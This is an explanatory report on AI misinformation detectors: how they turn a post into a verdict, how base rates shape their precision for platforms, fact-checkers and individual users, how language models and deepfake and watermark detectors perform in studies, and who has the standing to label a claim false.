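# AI misinformation detectors: whether platforms, fact-checkers or individual users should deploy them, and what governance each setting needs

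## What is an AI misinformation detector, and who can deploy one?

An AI misinformation detector is a computer system that flags, scores, judges or corrects content that may be false. Detectors range from simple classifiers, which sort posts into categories such as "probably false" and "probably fine", to chatbots and research agents that search the web over many steps before answering. Misinformation means false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in the same way. This definition is practical for detectors because the text of a post seldom shows what its author intended.

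Platforms such as Facebook and X can use detectors to restrict posts, professional fact-checkers can use them when preparing published verdicts, and individuals can use them to decide what to believe. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) describes all three turning to AI verification. The software may be much the same in each case, but its mistakes affect different people.

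### From a post to a verdict

A hypothetical post reads "Health ministry pulls every batch of this winter's flu vaccine after 12 deaths", above a photograph of workers loading cartons into a lorry. The claim is false, and the photograph is a genuine one that a news agency took at an ordinary delivery three years earlier. Real posts also attach genuine images to false claims. Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiologist's false claims used to promote fake COVID-19 vaccine recall* describes one, examined by fact-checkers at the news agency AFP, that used footage of a doctor's 2022 testimony to a Texas Senate committee to promote a recall that never happened.

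CheckThat!, a recurring research competition for fact-checking software, divides the work into stages, listed in order in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026). The first is check-worthiness, meaning whether a claim deserves the human effort of checking it. Most posts are opinion, jokes or family news, but the flu post makes a factual claim about health and names an authority, so it should score high. Somebody has to find the post first. Fact-checkers do this monitoring routinely, but AI research has paid it little attention, according to *Autonomation, not Automation* (Hrckova, Moro and colleagues, 2022), a study based on interviews with fact-checkers at five Central European organisations.

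The next step is claim matching, which means recognising that a new post repeats a claim someone has already checked. *Claim2Vec* (2026) distinguishes between classifying whether two claims mean the same thing and searching a database of fact-checks for claims similar to a new one. If a Spanish fact-checker debunked the flu recall claim on Monday and the English post appears on Tuesday, a good multilingual matcher links the two and saves most of the remaining work.

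Matching goes wrong when small differences in wording change the meaning. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes three images: a misleading one about public health, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a near-identical version in which two changed words make the headline accurate. People can easily tell which of these repeat the false claim, but software struggles to. In the case of the flu post, a pharmacist might accurately write, "Health ministry pulls one batch of this winter's flu vaccine after labelling error", and a loose matcher would treat the notice as another copy of the hoax.

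If nothing matches, the detector looks for evidence, such as the ministry's recall page, news reports or earlier copies of the photograph. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) notes that this step usually relies on standard search engines, which rank pages by relevance, and a relevant page may not show whether a claim is true. A false claim about a recall is also hard to refute because ministries do not normally announce that they haven't ordered one. Struß and colleagues observe that counter-evidence for a false claim may not exist, which is one reason human fact-checkers trace a claim back to its source.

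The verdict stage compares the claim with the evidence and produces a label or score. Some systems keep the graded scales that fact-checkers use. Warren and colleagues report that others merge "true" with "mostly true", or "mixed evidence" with "unproven". These choices matter early in a rumour, when the right answer about the flu post may be that no recall notice has been found yet.

The last stage is the written explanation. CheckThat! added this stage only in 2026, asking competitors to generate a full article with citations from a claim, a verdict and a set of evidence documents. Struß and colleagues report that in earlier tests, articles by large language models (the technology behind chatbots) were much worse than those by experts, especially at building a coherent argument from the evidence. Different readers also need different explanations. The ten fact-checking professionals Warren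 and colleagues interviewed wanted to retrace the path to the verdict, see the specific evidence and know where information was missing. A parent deciding about a vaccination tomorrow would presumably accept a less detailed explanation.

A single language model can run most of this sequence. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), one model breaks a claim into sub-claims, retrieves and summarises evidence, then writes a justification and a verdict. The flu post would yield at least three sub-claims: that the ministry ordered a recall, that it covers every batch, and that 12 people died because of the vaccine. The photograph adds an unstated fourth, that it shows the recall under way.

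### Why checking for AI-made images is a different task

A synthetic-media detector estimates whether AI made or altered an image, recording or video. It should correctly report that the flu photograph is authentic, even though the post that uses it is false.

Misleading pictures are usually authentic ones shown in a misleading context. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) collected about 66,000 image posts that contributors to Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, had marked as potentially misleading. Of these, 60.2% used authentic pictures in a misleading context, 23.3% used edited pictures and 16.3% used AI-generated ones. Among videos, 75.6% used authentic footage in a misleading context. Keyword rules and an AI model assigned these labels, and hand checks of a sample agreed with them in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the category.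 The data cover only posts that somebody noticed and that were still online, so the proportions across all of X may differ. The volume of AI-generated material was also rising. Still, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, cite a count across 49 fact-checking organisations in which reused real images also ranked first in 2026. They say that the images in such posts contain no manipulation for a detector to find.

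To detect a mismatch, a tool has to read the picture and caption together. Jaidka and colleagues built their chatbot on one such tool, Sniffer, which first checks whether the picture contradicts its caption and then whether outside evidence supports the claimed context. For example, an earlier copy of the flu photograph, with its original date, would expose the hoax. According to *MIC* (2026), however, most approaches to detecting AI-generated images address how the picture was made and not whether it fits the claim.

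People readily confuse whether an image is AI-generated with whether a claim is false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 participants in the EU and the United States 24 simulated posts that combined true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images. "AI-Generated" labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, as intended. But they also made participants more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images. The flu post pairs a false claim with a human-made image, so a platform that labels synthetic images accurately could make it more convincing.

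Sometimes the origin of an image is in dispute. AAP FactCheck's *Fake BBC report spreads more COVID vaccine fear*, from March 2026, examined a picture of a television screen showing a supposed BBC alert that vaccinated people would soon die. An AI detection tool found a sign of digital alteration, which was direct evidence against the claim that the BBC had broadcast the alert. The fact-checker also asked the BBC, which said the alert was fake.

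### From a score to an action

Suppose a classifier gives the flu post a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. This means an 83% chance that the post is false only if someone has tested the classifier and found that about 83% of posts with that score are false. The score triggers action only if it is above a set level, called the threshold.

A platform can set several thresholds. With invented figures, it might remove posts that score above 0.95, demote those between 0.80 and 0.95 (show them to fewer people), and send those between 0.60 and 0.80 to a human reviewer. Under these rules, the flu post loses most of its audience, and so does the pharmacist's accurate notice if its resemblance to the hoax gives it a score of 0.81. If the platform raises the demotion threshold to 0.85 without changing the classifier, both posts go to a reviewer instead, or circulate without restriction if no reviewers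 are available.

Meta describes the same division of labour in its own systems, where a model predicts whether content breaks a rule and separate enforcement technology deletes it, demotes it or passes it to a review team. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, most removals in 2023 were automatic, often before anyone had seen the post. Meta can change the thresholds for these actions. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg's January 2025 announcement that Meta would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content". This decision about which errors to tolerate applied to rule-breaking content in general, not only misinformation.

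Human review means that a person examines the post and has the power to change the outcome, so clicking "confirm" without the time to look or the authority to disagree does not count. Review can happen before an action, as with the posts that score between 0.60 and 0.80 above, or afterwards, when someone complains. Meta's *How review teams work* explains that each reviewer works through a queue of posts. The reviewers' decisions also train the software.

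Fact-checkers and individuals also have thresholds, though they may be unwritten. In a newsroom tool, the threshold determines which claims appear on the morning's list. A chatbot may give its user only a sentence, such as "I found no evidence of a recall", instead of a score, and the user decides how firm that sentence must sound before they keep the appointment.

### The same post in three settings

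The settings differ in who sees the detector's output, who acts on it, who is harmed by an error, and whether that person ever learns of the error. These are the differences for the flu post and its accurate counterpart.

| Test | Platform | Professional fact-checker | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the output? | The enforcement system, sometimes a reviewer | A fact-checker or editor | The person who asked |
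| Who acts on it? | The platform, by labelling, demoting or removing the post | The fact-checker, by investigating and publishing a verdict | The same person, by believing, sharing or ignoring the post |
| Who bears the cost of an error? | The person who posted, and readers | At first the fact-checker, in lost time; after publication, the person with the wrong verdict, and readers | The person who asked, and anyone who relies on their judgement |
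| Does that person learn of it? | The poster may, if the platform sends a notice; readers seldom do | Often, since the verdict is public | Rarely, since the exchange is private |

When a platform's detector wrongly flags the pharmacist's notice, the effect depends heavily on whether the platform removes the notice or demotes it. If the platform removes it, she can see that it is gone. If the platform demotes it, the notice stays on her page, and she may assume that people weren't interested. Her customers, who would have checked the batch number on their own box, don't know there was a warning. If the detector instead misses the hoax, the people harmed are readers who skip a vaccination, and a correction may never reach them.

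In a fact-checking organisation, a fact-checker reviews the detector's output before anything is published. If the tool wrongly flags the pharmacist's notice, the fact-checker loses an afternoon checking it. If the fact-checker misses the error, it appears under the organisation's name, and the pharmacist and the ministry can both dispute it. The organisation may not visibly correct it, though. Stremlau and colleagues summarise research on members of a European fact-checking network, which found that correction practices depend more on each organisation's culture than on shared norms. If the tool leaves the hoax off the morning's list, there is no verdict to dispute. The fact-checker and platform settings can also overlap. Under third-party fact-checking, a platform pays independent fact-checkers for ratings that lead to labels and reduced distribution, so a mistaken verdict would also reduce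 the notice's reach.

Someone who pastes the flu post into a chatbot sees the result, decides how to act on it, and bears the consequences if it is wrong. Errors in this setting leave very little trace, although it looks like the mildest arrangement because no one else has a post removed or is officially discredited. If a chatbot tells fifty customers that the pharmacist's notice is a hoax, she loses their trust but has no formal decision to challenge.

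Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation has to explain a decision, answer for its consequences and put right what went wrong. In an appeal, a person affected by a decision asks someone with the power to reverse it to review it. Appeals depend on the fourth test, because the pharmacist cannot contest a demotion she does not know about. Accountability can also cover errors that nobody has appealed, since an auditor or regulator could ask a platform how many accurate health notices it demoted last month.

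### What researchers said their detectors were for

The answers to the four tests depend on who uses a detector, but for a long time designers seldom specified the user. In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) examined the introductions and abstracts of 100 highly cited papers from 2008 to 2021. They recorded what each system did, how it was meant to be used, by whom and for what purpose. The aim in 82 of the papers was to limit misinformation. In 56%, they found an account of use too vague to assess. A paper could contain several accounts, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

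| Intended use | What the papers proposed | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Vague identification | Find misinformation, with no word on what happens next | 31% |
| Automated external fact-checking | Replace fact-checkers' work entirely | 22% |
| Vague opposition | Fight misinformation, by unstated means | 19% |
| Assisted external fact-checking | Help journalists who write fact-checks | 18% |
| Vague debunking | Produce refutations, with no clear user | 14% |
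| Assisted media consumption | Help readers judge what they see | 8% |
| Scientific curiosity | Learn about language or AI | 8% |
| Assisted knowledge curation | Help maintain stores such as Wikipedia | 7% |
| Assisted internal fact-checking | Check journalists' work before publication | 4% |
| Automated content moderation | Moderate platforms without people | 4% |
| Law enforcement | Serve as a lie detector | 1% |

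Only 51% of even the clear accounts named an intended user, compared with 7.1% for vague identification and none for vague debunking. Helping individual readers appeared in 8% of papers. The platform setting had the weakest coverage. The few papers that addressed it proposed automating moderation, and none proposed a tool to assist human moderators, although Meta alone relies on thousands of them.

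The papers' methods also often failed to match their aims. Of the papers that set out to replace fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification and only 31% included any search for evidence. A classifier that doesn't search for evidence could label the flu post false without checking the ministry's recall page. Schlichtkrull and colleagues guess that some of the vagueness arises because competing for the top score on a shared dataset is easier than testing a tool with the people meant to use it.

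Their sample favours older papers, which have had time to gather citations. Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, applied a similar scheme to 102 papers from 2023 and 2024. The share of papers on full automation fell from 22.0% to 7.8%, while the share on assisting external fact-checkers rose from 18.0% to 27.5%. This time an AI tool assigned the categories, and its labels often differed from human ones. On test papers, the overlap between the two (labels in common, divided by all labels that either gave) averaged about 35%. The fall in full automation is large enough to be believable, but its exact size is doubtful. The share on vague debunking also rose, but the tool sometimes defaults to that category by mistake.

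## How often are detectors wrong, and what does that mean in each setting?

A detector can miss a false post or flag one that is accurate or harmless. Sensitivity is the share of false posts that it flags, and specificity is the share of all other posts that it leaves alone. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are misinformation, which is how likely a given flag is to be right. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is the share of misinformation among all the posts the detector examines.

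### One detector in three settings

Suppose a detector flags 90% of false posts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of other posts (a specificity of 95%). If a platform runs it on a million posts, 1% of which are false, it flags 9,000 of the 10,000 false posts and 49,500 of the 990,000 others, so only about 15% of its flags are right. In a fact-checker's queue, perhaps 30% of posts are false, because somebody has already picked out the suspicious ones, and about 89% of the detector's flags would be right. If a user checks only posts they already doubt, and half of those are false, about 95% of the flags would be right.

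| | Platform | Fact-checker's queue | Posts a user doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts examined | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 1% | 30% | 50% |
| False posts flagged | 9,000 | 270 | 450 |
| Other posts flagged | 49,500 | 35 | 25 |
| Precision | 15% | 89% | 95% |
| False posts missed | 1,000 | 30 | 50 |
| Share of unflagged posts that are false | 0.1% | 4.3% | 9.5% |

With sensitivity *s*, base rate *b* and false positive rate *f* (the 5% above), precision is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, because there are so many ordinary posts to misclassify. To reach 90% precision on the platform at the same sensitivity, the detector could wrongly flag at most 1,000 of the 990,000 ordinary posts, a false positive rate of about 0.1% instead of 5%.

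If the platform removed everything the detector flagged, it would take down more than five acceptable posts for every false one. The flags could still help human reviewers by narrowing a million posts to 58,500 and raising the share that are misinformation from 1% to 15%.

For an individual, the detector's weak point is the false posts it misses. Nearly one in ten of the doubtful posts it passes is false, compared with about one in a thousand of the posts it passes on the platform. A parent who checks the flu post because it looks odd can take only limited comfort if the detector doesn't flag it.

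### What the example leaves out

Running a second detector with the same error rates on the flagged posts would raise the platform's precision from 15% to about 77% if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. The second would flag 8,100 of the 9,000 false posts and only 2,475 of the 49,500 others. But two language models trained on much the same text will tend to misjudge the same posts. If the second repeated all of the first one's false positives, precision would stay at about 15% or fall slightly.

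Errors also cluster by claim. A detector that mistakes the pharmacist's accurate recall notice for the hoax will probably do so for every pharmacist who posts it. A detector with a 5% false positive rate over a year could therefore flag most of the country's accurate recall notices on a single day. Likewise, fifty customers who ask the same chatbot about the notice may all get the same wrong answer.

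The example also treats all errors as equal, although hiding a real recall notice can do far more harm than hiding a football rumour. On the platform, wrong flags outnumber right ones by 5.5 to 1, so acting on every flag is worthwhile only if the average benefit of catching a false post is more than 5.5 times the average harm of wrongly acting on an acceptable one. That might be true for putting a mild label on posts about poisoning, but it is hard to believe for removing political posts.

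The 90% and 95% would also vary between settings. Fact-checkers and users who doubt a post see harder cases, because people don't usually ask for checks on posts they have no reason to doubt. The detector would probably make more mistakes on these cases, so the precision figures for those two settings are likely too high.

The base rate itself is often a guess. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, cite an analysis of 2016 US election news in which the measured share of misinformation ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on which reference site the researchers used to define it. The detector above would have a precision of 27% if the share were 2%, and 92% if it were 40%.

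### How well language models judge claims

The 90% and 95% were invented. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides real figures. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. The models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model was given the claim and who had made it, and had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it lacked enough information.

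The researchers scored the answers by macro F1. F1 combines precision and sensitivity for one label into a number between 0 and 1, and macro F1 averages those numbers across all labels, counting rare and common labels equally. Random guessing among six labels would score about 0.17 at best. Standard models without search scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained only 0.06 on average.

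Web search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score and 0.35 to GPT-4o mini's, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page. DeVerna and colleagues call the gains from search moderate, which seems to understate GPT-4o's improvement.

They then built a database of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the handful closest to the claim. This curated evidence raised macro F1 by 233% on average. The best standard model, GPT-4o, rose from 0.27 to 0.90, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, Stanford's own account of the study.

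To score that 0.90, the models mostly had to recognise the matching fact-check and repeat its rating, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and the right summary was among the closest six 98% of the time. This is closer to claim matching than to checking a claim from scratch. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited more by missing information than by weak reasoning. Their result supports this for claims that somebody has already checked. It doesn't show how a model would handle the flu post on the morning it appeared, and they say performance on breaking news may be worse.

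These models are now old. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, some of them newer, on 3,578 claims about politics and finance in five languages. The claims came from posts that had received helpful Community Notes in 2025, and the models only had to answer true or false. These are the macro F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for the three models that could search the web.

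| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

GPT-5-nano's direct answers scored about as well as a program that always answered "true". Search helped all three models, this time including Google's. Giving the models the links that the note's writer had cited helped further, which fits DeVerna and colleagues' finding about curated evidence.

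In the most current broad comparison, *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tested seven commercial models in October 2026. Three came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5), three from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and one from Google (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The prompt contained a PolitiFact claim and a short profile of the person posting it, but no evidence. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranged from 0.62 to 0.79, where guessing would give 0.5. The two weakest models called 68% to 70% of the true claims false. A model with those figures catches about 93% of false claims, but if half of all posts were false, only about 57% of the posts it flagged would be false.

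AlDahoul and Zaki mainly tested whether models rate a claim as more suspect when the poster has a lower-status job. None of the seven did, but all rated claims as more suspect when the poster had two earlier posts rated false. The increase was 1.3 to 7 points in the six models that gave ratings out of 100. This is sensible if the earlier ratings were right, but if they were wrong, the detector's past mistakes will make it rate the pharmacist's next accurate notice as more suspect.

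Current models can do much better on narrower tasks. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system for checking scientific claims that combines several models and handles each claim according to the type of evidence attached to it. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 included, the system scored 96.2 out of 100 on development data, with claims scored in pairs. It also came first or tied for first in all four categories of a blind official test.

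A detector can also make errors when it explains its verdict. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports results from a public leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, that measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a document they are given. In October 2026, this hallucination rate ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A chatbot could therefore correctly call the flu post false but attribute to the ministry a statement it never made.

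### Why laboratory scores fail to carry over

Researchers have reported high scores in this field for years. Xiao and Mayer's *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a review that has since been updated, covers 248 papers published between 2009 and 2024. About 70% of the papers that gave performance figures reported accuracy above 80% on at least one task. Xiao and Mayer nevertheless concluded that fully automated detection had limited efficacy, and most of their reasons concern how researchers had built the tests.

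Many of the older detectors relied on proxies such as angry wording, a disreputable source or a suspicious pattern of sharing, and never checked whether a claim was true. A detector of angry wording would miss a hoax written in calm official prose, like the flu post. In the one article-checking paper that tested against writers trying to evade detection, accuracy fell from above 80% to about 50%.

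The datasets were often old and narrow. About half of the papers on checking single claims relied on PolitiFact or LIAR, a 2017 dataset of PolitiFact claims. Among papers on whole articles, 42% trained and tested their detectors on the same topic, such as one election, so a detector could score well by learning that topic's vocabulary. Some datasets also included credibility scores for the speakers, which partly revealed the answer. Only one of the claim-checking methods had been tested in real time, although many of the papers cited speed as the reason to automate.

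Leaked answers remain a problem, partly because language models are trained on so much of the web. PolitiFact's archive is public, and AlDahoul and Zaki drew their claims from a dataset derived from LIAR, so the seven commercial models may well have been trained on the verdicts. If so, their true ability on new claims is even lower. *SciTrue* documents a cruder leak, in which the order of the claims in the released data revealed their labels.

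A detector can also get claims right from their wording alone. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on four datasets. On ClimateCheck, a set of social media claims about the climate, the most accurate model was given no evidence, only the text of the claims. It was right 62% of the time, presumably because true and false claims in that dataset tend to be worded differently. A system that led on biomedical claims, with a macro F1 of 0.70, scored 0.31 on the climate claims.

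The same study shows that accuracy depends heavily on finding the right documents. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the evidence the systems had found with evidence chosen by human annotators, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. On ClimateCheck, the language models did worse with poor evidence than with none. These were Llama 3.1 models, and the two specialist systems came from a competition that limited them to one modest graphics card and a minute per claim, so the best systems of 2026 would probably score higher. They are still likely to depend on good evidence, given how much search helped Grok 4.3.

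Models that use search avoid some of the weaknesses that Xiao and Mayer described. They can look up the ministry's recall page instead of judging the post's tone, and they don't need retraining for each new topic. Search matters most for recent facts. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff among them. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered only 24 of 103 open questions correctly. With search, the difficulty lies in finding and reading the evidence, and the paper mainly studies models that miss an answer their own search has made available.

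Most tests of models with search are also easier than a real emergency. When GPT-4o could search, 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. In *CommunityFact*, the models searched months after contributors had written the notes, so journalists and fact-checkers could already have covered many of the claims. A correction could prevent the most missed vaccinations in the first hours of the flu rumour, when there would be no article to find.

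A detector can reach a correct verdict through different reasoning from a fact-checker's. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B on ten false claims from 2025 and 2026. Each model identified most of the claims as false, but 65% of GPT-5's reasoning matched a human fact-checker's, compared with 28% of Claude's and 12% of Qwen's. Ten claims are too few for firm conclusions, and in the paper's main dataset, the evidence still supported most of the reasoning that differed from the fact-checkers'.

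Average scores also hide differences between languages and topics. With search, Grok 4.3 scored 92.5 on financial claims in Japanese and 77.0 on those in French. GPT-5-nano's gap between the same two groups was 24 points. English was not always the easiest language, so tools do not necessarily get worse outside English. However, *CommunityFact* covers only five languages, all of them large, and gives no scores for languages such as Slovak or Swahili.

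Detectors' scores are also limited by disputable labels. When Singh and colleagues independently checked a sample of their claims, they disagreed with the label taken from the Community Note in 9.7% of cases, some of which involved contested history or law. Beyond a certain point, a higher score may only mean that a model agrees more closely with the people who wrote the notes. The dataset also leaves out claims that depend on a picture or video, which need different tools.

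### How reliable synthetic-media detectors are

Most synthetic-media detectors look for traces that a generator leaves in an image, recording or video. They work well on generators they were trained on. One detector in the survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) has an AUC of around 99% on controlled test sets, but 80% to 81% on WildDeepfake, a set collected from the internet. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. Random guessing would give 50%.

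Generators change quickly, and many of these detectors do poorly on fakes from recent ones. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published detectors on a new collection of 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 fakes from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. The best detector had an AUROC of 69.7%. Another, DFD-FCG, got 49.8%, down from 94.3% on an earlier collection of deepfakes. On fakes from commercial generators it got 34.5%, which means it usually rated a fake as more genuine than a real clip.

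All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, an older dataset of manipulated faces, while the new fakes are entire generated scenes. The test is therefore better evidence of what happens when nobody updates a detector than of the best a company could build today. People also did poorly. Shown the clips without sound, they correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76% of the real ones. At those rates, if half the clips were fake, a person who called a clip fake would be right about 69% of the time.

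Commercial tools do better than free ones, but they also lose accuracy outside the laboratory. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a test on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, in which open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that commercial products in that test scored well below their advertised accuracy. It also recommends reporting coverage, the share of items on which a tool gives any verdict. A tool that judges only 40 of 100 images and gets 38 of them right can advertise 95% accuracy, but it doesn't help a fact-checker who needs a verdict on one of the other 60.

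Watermarking, a newer approach to detection, can interfere with these detectors. Some companies put inaudible watermarks in the speech their AI generates, and detectors trained on that speech may learn to treat a watermark as a sign of fakery. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) added watermarks to genuine recordings and found that a commercial detector's false positive rate rose from about 4% to 13%. The detector still caught nearly all the fakes, with or without a watermark. A politician embarrassed by a genuine recording, for example, could add a watermark to make a detector more likely to flag it as fake.

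### What a watermark check can establish

Watermark checks are narrower than general detection. The generator hides a signal in an image, video, recording or text as it produces it, and a matching detector later looks for that signal. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's SynthID. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, and that its adopters include OpenAI, Nvidia and ElevenLabs. On 7 October Google opened a public detection site. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) says the site covers content from Google's AI and its partners' tools. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models* (Romero, 2026) says Apple's models will follow "soon".

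A positive result for Google's SynthID watermark is strong evidence that AI was involved, since the watermark is unlikely to appear in a picture by chance. In July 2026 it exposed a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell, amid rumours about his health. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark had survived screenshots and resharing across several platforms. But a positive result does not mean the whole scene is invented, because the watermark also appears when someone uses Google's AI to edit part of a genuine photograph.

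A negative result establishes much less. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for checks in the Gemini app, says that if the app finds no watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the file, though another company's might have. That claim is too strong, because the same page says repeated alterations can make the watermark undetectable. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, found that SynthID's detector missed a Google-made image after someone photographed it on a screen. It also cites a Reuters test in which Meta's watermark detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Images from open-source generators may never have had a watermark, and someone planning a hoax can use one of those generators.

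A watermark check probably has very high specificity. Its sensitivity is unknown and depends on how many of the fakes in circulation came from participating companies. The check suits a fact-checker, who can publish a positive result as one piece of evidence and keep investigating after a negative one. It is riskier for an individual who reads "no watermark found" as "real".

The way a tool presents its result can add errors. In January 2026 the White House posted a doctored photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) reports that Google's tool gave contradictory answers when reporters asked whether Google's AI had altered the picture.

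Watermarks in text are much weaker, because rewording removes them. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested a research version of SynthID for text. The detector found the mark in only 20% of marked passages, and paraphrasing then erased it from 58 of the 59 passages where it had been found. The detector also wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts, including a standard sentence for typing practice.

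## Who has the standing to call a post false?

Even a detector that matched its labels perfectly would only reproduce the judgements of whoever supplied them. GPT-4o scored 0.90 when given PolitiFact's summaries, but that score measured agreement with PolitiFact, so a reader who rejects PolitiFact's authority has no reason to accept the detector's. To have standing, an arbiter needs good grounds for its decisions, and the people affected need to accept its right to make them. Readers may distrust a careful fact-checker or trust a careless friend, so an arbiter can meet one condition without meeting the other.

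### Where the labels come from

Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues followed the construction of one detector over about eight months for *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (2023). Two of the four researchers are social scientists, and the other two were building the detector in a project called CLARITI. The project's dataset linked roughly 13,000 claims examined by 115 fact-checking organisations to more than 20 million tweets. The researchers argue that such labels are contingent, because the builders made a reasonable choice at each step but other reasonable choices would have produced a different detector.

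The first choice is which topics and claims to include in the dataset. Fact-checkers mostly examine statements they suspect, so about 95% of CLARITI's claims were labeled misinformation. A program that labeled everything misinformation would have been about 95% accurate on this data but useless on a platform. The team reported separate F1 scores for the two categories instead of overall accuracy. They considered adding accurate articles from trusted outlets but decided against it, because the detector might have learned to tell the two collections apart instead of telling true from false.

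Fact-checking organisations use different scales, so combining their verdicts requires further choices. CLARITI's builders trained a model to translate every verdict into "factual", "misinformation" or "other", with "half true" becoming "misinformation". They discarded "other", which held inconclusive verdicts, and kept only claims with unanimous verdicts. A detector trained on this data therefore gets no examples of claims that fact-checkers disagree about. If the pharmacist's notice gave the right batch number but the wrong reason for the recall, a fact-checker might rate it half true, and it would get the same label as the hoax.

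Whether a claim is labelled false can also depend on when it is checked. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues recount that for most of 2020, Western media widely dismissed the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan as a conspiracy theory. Early in 2021, growing calls to take the claim seriously led the World Health Organization (WHO) to investigate further, and fact-checkers changed their position. PolitiFact removed its original assessment from its database and called the claim "widely disputed". During the controversy, Facebook's software wrongly labelled an article critical of the WHO as misinformation, and the company corrected the label after the outlet complained.

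Nobody had shown that the leak happened, so the claim moved only from "false" to "unresolved". The original mistake was to treat a lack of good evidence for the claim as proof against it. A detector trained on verdicts from 2020 would keep labelling the claim false until somebody retrained it. CLARITI's unanimity rule wouldn't have helped if every fact-checker who examined the claim that year had rejected it. If the team had rebuilt the dataset a year later, "widely disputed" would presumably have counted as "other" and the claim would have dropped out, leaving the detector with no label for it. Neither version could have shown users that the question was open.

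The study covers a single project, and its authors say it doesn't support general claims about the field. They also accept that deferring to scientists is a reasonable bias to build in. Most hoaxes never go through such a reversal, and the flu post will still be false next year. The argument applies most strongly to new claims on unsettled questions. Detectors that search the web can find revised verdicts, which reduces the problem of outdated ones, but someone still has to decide which websites count as reliable.

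### Can fact-checking be objective?

The American political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler raised a more basic objection in their 2013 article *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*. They argued that fact-checkers treat political statements as if the facts behind them were unambiguous. In their account, fact-checkers choose statements without a systematic method, split or combine them, and rule on causes and predictions that no one can verify. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues take up the point about predictions. If a politician says that a tax will eliminate 50,000 jobs, a fact-checker can judge whether the forecast is plausible, but can't rule it true or false until the tax has been in force.

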